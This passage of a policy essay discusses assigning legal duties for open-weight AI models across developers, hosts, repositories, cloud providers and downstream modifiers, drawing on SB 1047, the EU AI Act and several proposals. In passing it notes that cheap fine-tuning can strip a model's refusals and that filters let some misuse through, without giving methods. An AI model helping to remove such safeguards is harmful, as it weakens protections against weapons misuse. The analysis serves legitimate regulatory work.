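| Duties that follow control | Each party proves it handled its own step properly | Only the user controls a private copy, and the user may be the danger |
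| Common limit on residual risk | The supplier proves that expected harm is below the limit | Nobody can estimate rare disasters well |
| Capability trigger | The developer proves what the model can't do | Abilities are hard to measure, and the trigger doesn't settle what the duties should be |

### What each design demands

Imposing the same duty on every model supplier can unintentionally ban open-weight releases. A developer can withdraw a closed model but not published weights, so a rule requiring every supplier to be able to withdraw its model would prohibit publishing weights. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider duties such as monitoring use, screening customers and restricting modifications, and conclude that many of them would be impractical for open models. A legislature may have good reasons to stop some releases, but it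 should examine the models before deciding.

Assigning duties according to control makes each party responsible only for what it can change. A developer answers for its tests, a host for its filters, and a self-hosting hospital for who can log in. But once a fraudster has the weights, he alone controls his copy, and requiring him to supervise himself adds little to the law against fraud. Assigning duties this way can also reward a developer for giving up control, since it has fewer duties after it publishes the weights. To prevent that, the law has to treat publication as a step that the developer controls and must justify.

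Setting the same limit on residual risk for hosted and open-weight models lets each supplier choose how to meet it. Suppose equal numbers of people try to misuse a hosted model and an open-weight one. In Anthropic's tests, its 2025 filter let 4.4 percent of attempts through. If hostile users can strip every safeguard from the open-weight model, all their attempts succeed, so each success would have to do about 23 times less harm for the model to meet the same limit. Its developer might reduce the harm that much by filtering the training data or publishing a weaker model.

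The developer could set out its argument in a safety case, a document that links each claim about risk to evidence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this approach as particularly valuable for decisions about open weights. But there are no useful statistics on AI-assisted pandemics, so honest experts could estimate the risk very differently. A bad estimate matters more for an open-weight model, because its developer can't add safeguards later. Limiting the risk from each model also doesn't limit the total, because ten developers that each stay just below the limit together create almost ten times the risk permitted for one model.

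The EU decides which AI models pose systemic risk based on their capabilities. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, but the European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer, whose duties continue in the meantime. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the category, so a closed model with an excellent filter gets the same classification as an equally capable open-weight model without one. The filter counts only later, as a way of reducing the risk.

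The trigger therefore doesn't depend on whether a model is self-hosted or served through an API, but the Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change as AI improves. A developer that releases a model in 2029 with the abilities of the best 2026 models could have a good case that the model falls outside the category, even if those abilities are still dangerous.

### SB 1047's shutdown duty

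The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models above a certain size, and its duties depended partly on who controlled the model. It initially covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, along with very large modifications of such models. Before training a covered model, the developer had to build the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown."

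Developers of open models feared that SB 1047's shutdown requirement meant recalling copies they no longer had. The AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers lose control of a model once a third party downloads it, and that the bill didn't explain how a shutdown switch could then work. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, answered that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The version that passed made this limit explicit by defining a full shutdown as stopping the training of the model and the operation of all copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer."

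After a dangerous release, the developer would therefore have had to shut down only its own copies. Third-party hosts and people with private copies could have kept running theirs, because they did no training and so weren't developers. The bill also left the developer to describe in its safety plan when it would shut a model down, although the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an order.

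Another part of the bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut off any customer that used enough computing to train a covered model, whether the customer was training a model or running one. Those customers might have included a large host that rented its chips. The rule would hardly have affected anyone renting a single server, since eight H100s running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed would need about 1,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

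The developer's duty of care went further than the shutdown duty and covered copies the developer didn't control. An unmodified copy counted as a "covered model derivative," and the developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill also prohibited releasing a model if doing so posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. On its own, the shutdown duty would have been lighter for developers that gave their models away, but the release rule offset that advantage.

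However, the definition of a derivative had an odd gap. It included a copy that someone had fine-tuned (trained further) with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but only if this cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition excluded a copy that someone had cheaply trained to stop refusing requests, unless they also combined it with other software. This may have been a drafting mistake. Developers still had to explain how they tested for the risks of later modifications.

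A letter published by Mozilla (2024) compared open models to word processors, whose makers can't guarantee that nobody will write a ransom note. The comparison is a good argument against a duty to prevent all misuse, but the final bill required only reasonable care, and only to prevent very severe harm. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could get elsewhere. A model that explained how to make a weapon would be helping with the crime itself, which a word processor doesn't do for a kidnapper.

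In a letter to the speaker of California's Assembly, posted by House Science Committee Democrats, members of Congress objected that a developer could publish a model in another state and Californians could download it from there. The bill would have had more influence over companies that do business in California, but the objection is sound for a developer with no ties to the state.

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill regulated models by size and cost, although smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, without considering whether people used the model in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. These objections had little to do with copies. A rule based on the setting suits a hospital or bank, which knows how it uses a model, but works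 poorly for published weights because their developer can't know where people will use them.

The shutdown duty shrank further in SB 53, the law California passed instead. Amendments described in a July 2025 California Assembly committee analysis would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but not to have that ability.

### Buytaert's argument for following control

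In *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his website, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, argues that each party should answer for the decisions it makes about a model, and that users should answer for deliberate misuse. One company makes most of the important decisions about a closed model, but several parties share them when the weights are open. The developer decides how to train and test the model and whether to publish it, and a site such as Hugging Face decides how to check the files. A company that builds the model into a product decides what data it can read and which actions need a person's approval.

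The product builder's decisions matter because a model only produces output. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command works only if someone has connected the model to the database and given it permission. Rules on the product can therefore prevent many accidents whether the model is open or closed.

Buytaert draws on how Drupal handles responsibility. The project isn't to blame when someone builds a fraudulent website with its code, but it must handle reports of security flaws properly. Its security team keeps a flaw private until a fix is ready, then tells site owners to upgrade. This comparison works for careless users and honest mistakes, because an honest site owner wants the fix, but someone who chose an old model for its weak safeguards doesn't want them fixed.

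He once wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration for software, but he now thinks that approving a product for particular uses doesn't suit a model with countless uses. He prefers the way governments regulate driving, with standards for carmakers, tests for drivers and, in many states, liability for bars that serve visibly drunk customers who then hurt someone. But police can't see a model on a private machine as they can see cars on public roads, and its developer can't recall it as a carmaker can recall a car.

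Buytaert would let a government block a model's release only if it had clear evidence both that publishing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, not just shift access to another country or channel. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, though he thought one eventually would be.

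Both conditions have problems. Comparing a new open-weight model with a closed one can hide an increase in risk, because the closed model may contain the same knowledge but have a filter that keeps it out of answers. The condition about shifting access is right in principle, since a ban that only moves use elsewhere achieves little, but every government could excuse inaction by pointing to the others. The standard of clear evidence also favors release when only the developer has tested the model. It would work better alongside mandatory testing, which would give the government evidence while it could still act.

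### Third-party hosts

Hosts can stop misuse more easily than anyone except the developer, because they see requests and can refuse them. But the EU AI Act's duties for models seem not to cover a host that sells access to someone else's unmodified weights, because it neither developed the model nor first supplied it in the EU. The host would have other duties under the Act if it built the model into a product such as a chatbot.

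A law could require hosts to filter requests for a short list of severe dangers, keep logs, report incidents and stop serving a model when a regulator orders it. If the duty covered every host in a country, customers they refused would have to use a foreign host or run the model on their own machines. A filter like Anthropic's newer one would add little to a host's costs.

Such a duty would stop people who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model, and it would help investigators after an attack. It would have little effect on foreign hosts unless the government also restricted their payments or access to chips. It could also lead hosts to refuse legitimate users such as security teams, so a host should have to measure wrongful refusals as well as dangerous answers.

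### Repositories

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, proposes putting duties on the sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. It points out that after Italy banned the DeepSeek app, people could still download DeepSeek's weights, including from Hugging Face. A developer outside the EU may ignore the AI Act, but a large distribution site has more to lose from breaking it.

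CEPS doesn't specify the duties. A repository could confirm that files came from the named developer, show the results of safety tests, and hold back a very capable model until its developer files a report. It could also remove a dangerous model and warn account holders who had downloaded it. These duties would be most useful in the first days after a release, when most people go to one well-known page.

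A hosting site can easily recognize an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so modified copies are harder to find. Hugging Face already hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, and many seemed to be modified versions of others. Checking each one by hand would be impossible, so a sensible duty would cover only versions of the most capable models and copies that someone had reported.

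CEPS admits that files also spread through mirror sites and torrents, which pass data directly between users' computers. Members of r/LocalLLaMA predicted that removals would push people toward less trustworthy sources, where some copies could contain malicious code. A duty on repositories can therefore make a model harder to find and slow its spread, but can't recall the model.

### Rented computing and private machines

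The cluster provisions of SB 1047 are a detailed example of customer identification for rented computing. They would have required operators to record the identity, business purpose, payment details and contact information of any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, along with the internet addresses the customer connected from. Fines would have started at up to $50,000 for a first violation.

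The bill targeted training. Its definition of a cluster required at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 50,000 H100s at their top eight-bit speed. People who only run a finished model need far less, so a law meant to identify them would have to cover customers who rent a single large server. Cloud companies already know who pays for such servers, so the extra checks would be fairly cheap. These checks would help investigators trace an attack and might deter someone who didn't want to give a name.

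A cloud company that checks its customers' identities learns who rents each server but not what runs on it. It could inspect their work, but it would then see the data that hospitals and banks rent private servers to protect. Criminals can also evade the checks by using a stolen identity, a reseller or a foreign provider. A reasonable compromise would be to record identities routinely and look inside a server only with a warrant or after a specific report of misuse.

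These duties all depend on a company being between the user and the model. Someone who has the weights and the hardware to run them doesn't need a host, a repository, a cloud provider or even an internet connection. Police could search the machine, but they would first need a reason to suspect its owner. A government could keep a register of large AI servers, but it still wouldn't know what they ran, and the register would miss small models running on ordinary gaming computers.

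### Duties on downstream modifiers

Someone who trains a published model further can remove its safeguards or make it more capable. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, they take on a provider's duties under the AI Act only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

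The European Commission calls such cases exceptional. The threshold for Kimi K3 would be about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the earlier estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To reach it, a modifier would have to use slightly more compute on K3 than Moonshot used for the initial training of K2.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A slightly larger modification can therefore take a company from having no provider duties to having the heaviest duties in the Act.

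The compute used in a modification is a poor measure of its effect. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than using five times the training compute would have, and many raised them more than using twenty times the compute would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, and removing refusals can take even less. The one-third threshold protects ordinary businesses from paperwork, but it misses most of the changes that regulators have reason to worry about.

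SB 1047 set nearly the same threshold, at 30 percent of the compute that triggered the law, and added a cost threshold of $10 million. Its supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that a modifier had to count only its own fine-tuning, so a small company did not have to add up the work others had already done on an open model.

Williams and colleagues compare three responses to risky modifications. One is for a government to regulate modifiers directly, which lets it act against whoever made the change. But modifiers range from students to multinational corporations. Many would struggle with the cost, and some don't know enough about the original model to judge the risk. Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI's models, which allows modifications, grew from over 1,000 user organizations to over 18,000 during 2023.

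A regulator can instead regulate those who modify a model indirectly, through its original developer. The developer could be required to test what happens when others modify its model, leave a margin of safety and warn about dangerous changes. This keeps the number of regulated companies small. However, a cautious developer might forbid all modifications or store its customers' conversations for long periods. A company barred from training on certain data could also set up a subsidiary to do it. To prevent a similar tactic, SB 1047 directed courts to disregard company structures that unreasonably avoided liability.

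The remaining option is to pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary negligence law. That costs little, but a victim would have to show that a particular modification caused the harm, which is hard when whoever modified the model has all the records.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance, then requiring original developers to plan for modifications, and adding direct duties for some modifiers only if harm continues. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, though proving the cause is difficult. The direct duties would apply to modifiers of an already regulated model who knowingly make significant changes to its safeguards or have other reason to believe their change could create an unacceptable risk. These modifiers would have to register and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that they have taken measures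 against it.

This test matches the danger better than the EU's threshold because it covers changes that remove safeguards even when they cost little. Criminals won't register, but their failure to register could be easier to prove than a plan to build a weapon. Registration would burden hobbyists who remove a model's refusals in order to write horror stories, so the list of regulated models has to be short.

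### Tiered release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose basing a model's openness on evidence of its safety. Most models could stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was still valuable to science, the developer could give the weights only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank controls access to health data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, where they could experiment with it but not copy the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

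Licenses alone can't enforce such limits. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the license prohibited. Their system instead controls who gets the file, but a single recipient could still leak it. The restricted tier is therefore safer with fewer recipients, and the sandbox is safer than the restricted tier.

A developer also has little reason to join the system if its rivals don't. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They want national AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds, but they don't propose any numbers. Verification and sandboxes also cost money that a developer of free models may not have. A model in the restricted tier would lose the EU's open-source exemption, although one that dangerous would probably count as a systemic risk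 and have the full duties anyway.

### One model at a developer, a host and a hospital

Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train an open-weight model with about 100 billion active parameters. In tests, the model gives amateurs little help with weapons. A host sells access to it for $1 per million tokens. A hospital trains its own copy further on 100 million tokens of its own notes, then runs that copy to summarize patient records. The table assigns duties mainly according to what each party controls, and the model's ability determines whether they apply.

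| Party | Duties | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the model without safeguards and after hostile training, filter dangerous training data, and publish a report a month before the weights | Results that outside testers can repeat |
| Repository | Confirm where the files came from and hold the listing until the report is public | Record of the checks |
| Host | Filter for severe dangers, keep logs, report incidents and withdraw the model if ordered | Tests of its own copy, including wrongful refusals |
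| Hospital | Limit who can use the model, protect the copy from theft and check its summaries | Security records and clinical tests |

The hospital doesn't have to send its logs to anyone or install a weapons filter, because its staff are an unlikely source of attacks and, as in the earlier logging example, a uniform rule would cost it far more per token than it would cost a large host. If the hospital buys a finished product, the company that built the model into that product is responsible for the product's duties, and the developer keeps the duties for the model. EU law generally divides duties the same way, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

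The hospital's training uses about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold for this model. Suppose its toxicologists find that the model refuses questions about poisons, and they train it to answer them. The EU threshold would not cover this training either. Under the test by Williams and colleagues, the hospital would have to register because it knowingly removed a safeguard. It could show that the risk was acceptable by keeping the model on an internal network that only clinical staff can use. If the hospital later published the modified weights, it could no longer make that argument and would need to test them as a developer would.

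If the developer's tests had instead shown that the model gave serious help with weapons, the developer would have had to keep the weights private or release them only to verified users. The hospital might still qualify for a copy, but the host could serve the model only under a contract with the developer, as cloud companies do with Claude.

The tests could also miss a danger. Suppose that a year after release, a researcher discovers how to make the model help design a virus. The developer warns users and closes its own service, the repository removes the files, and the host blocks such requests or drops the model. The hospital can keep using the model if it guards its copy well. None of these steps stops an attacker who has already downloaded the weights.

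Suppose that without any of these duties, misuse of the model would cause 100 units of harm a year, 70 through hosts and 30 on private machines. When hosts add filters, a fifth of the misuse there moves to private machines, and the filters stop 90 percent of the rest. Harm through hosts falls to 5.6 units and harm on private machines rises to 44, for a total of about 50. Perfect filters could remove only another 5.6. If the developer had also filtered its training data, and this halved the harm in both channels, the total would be about 25.
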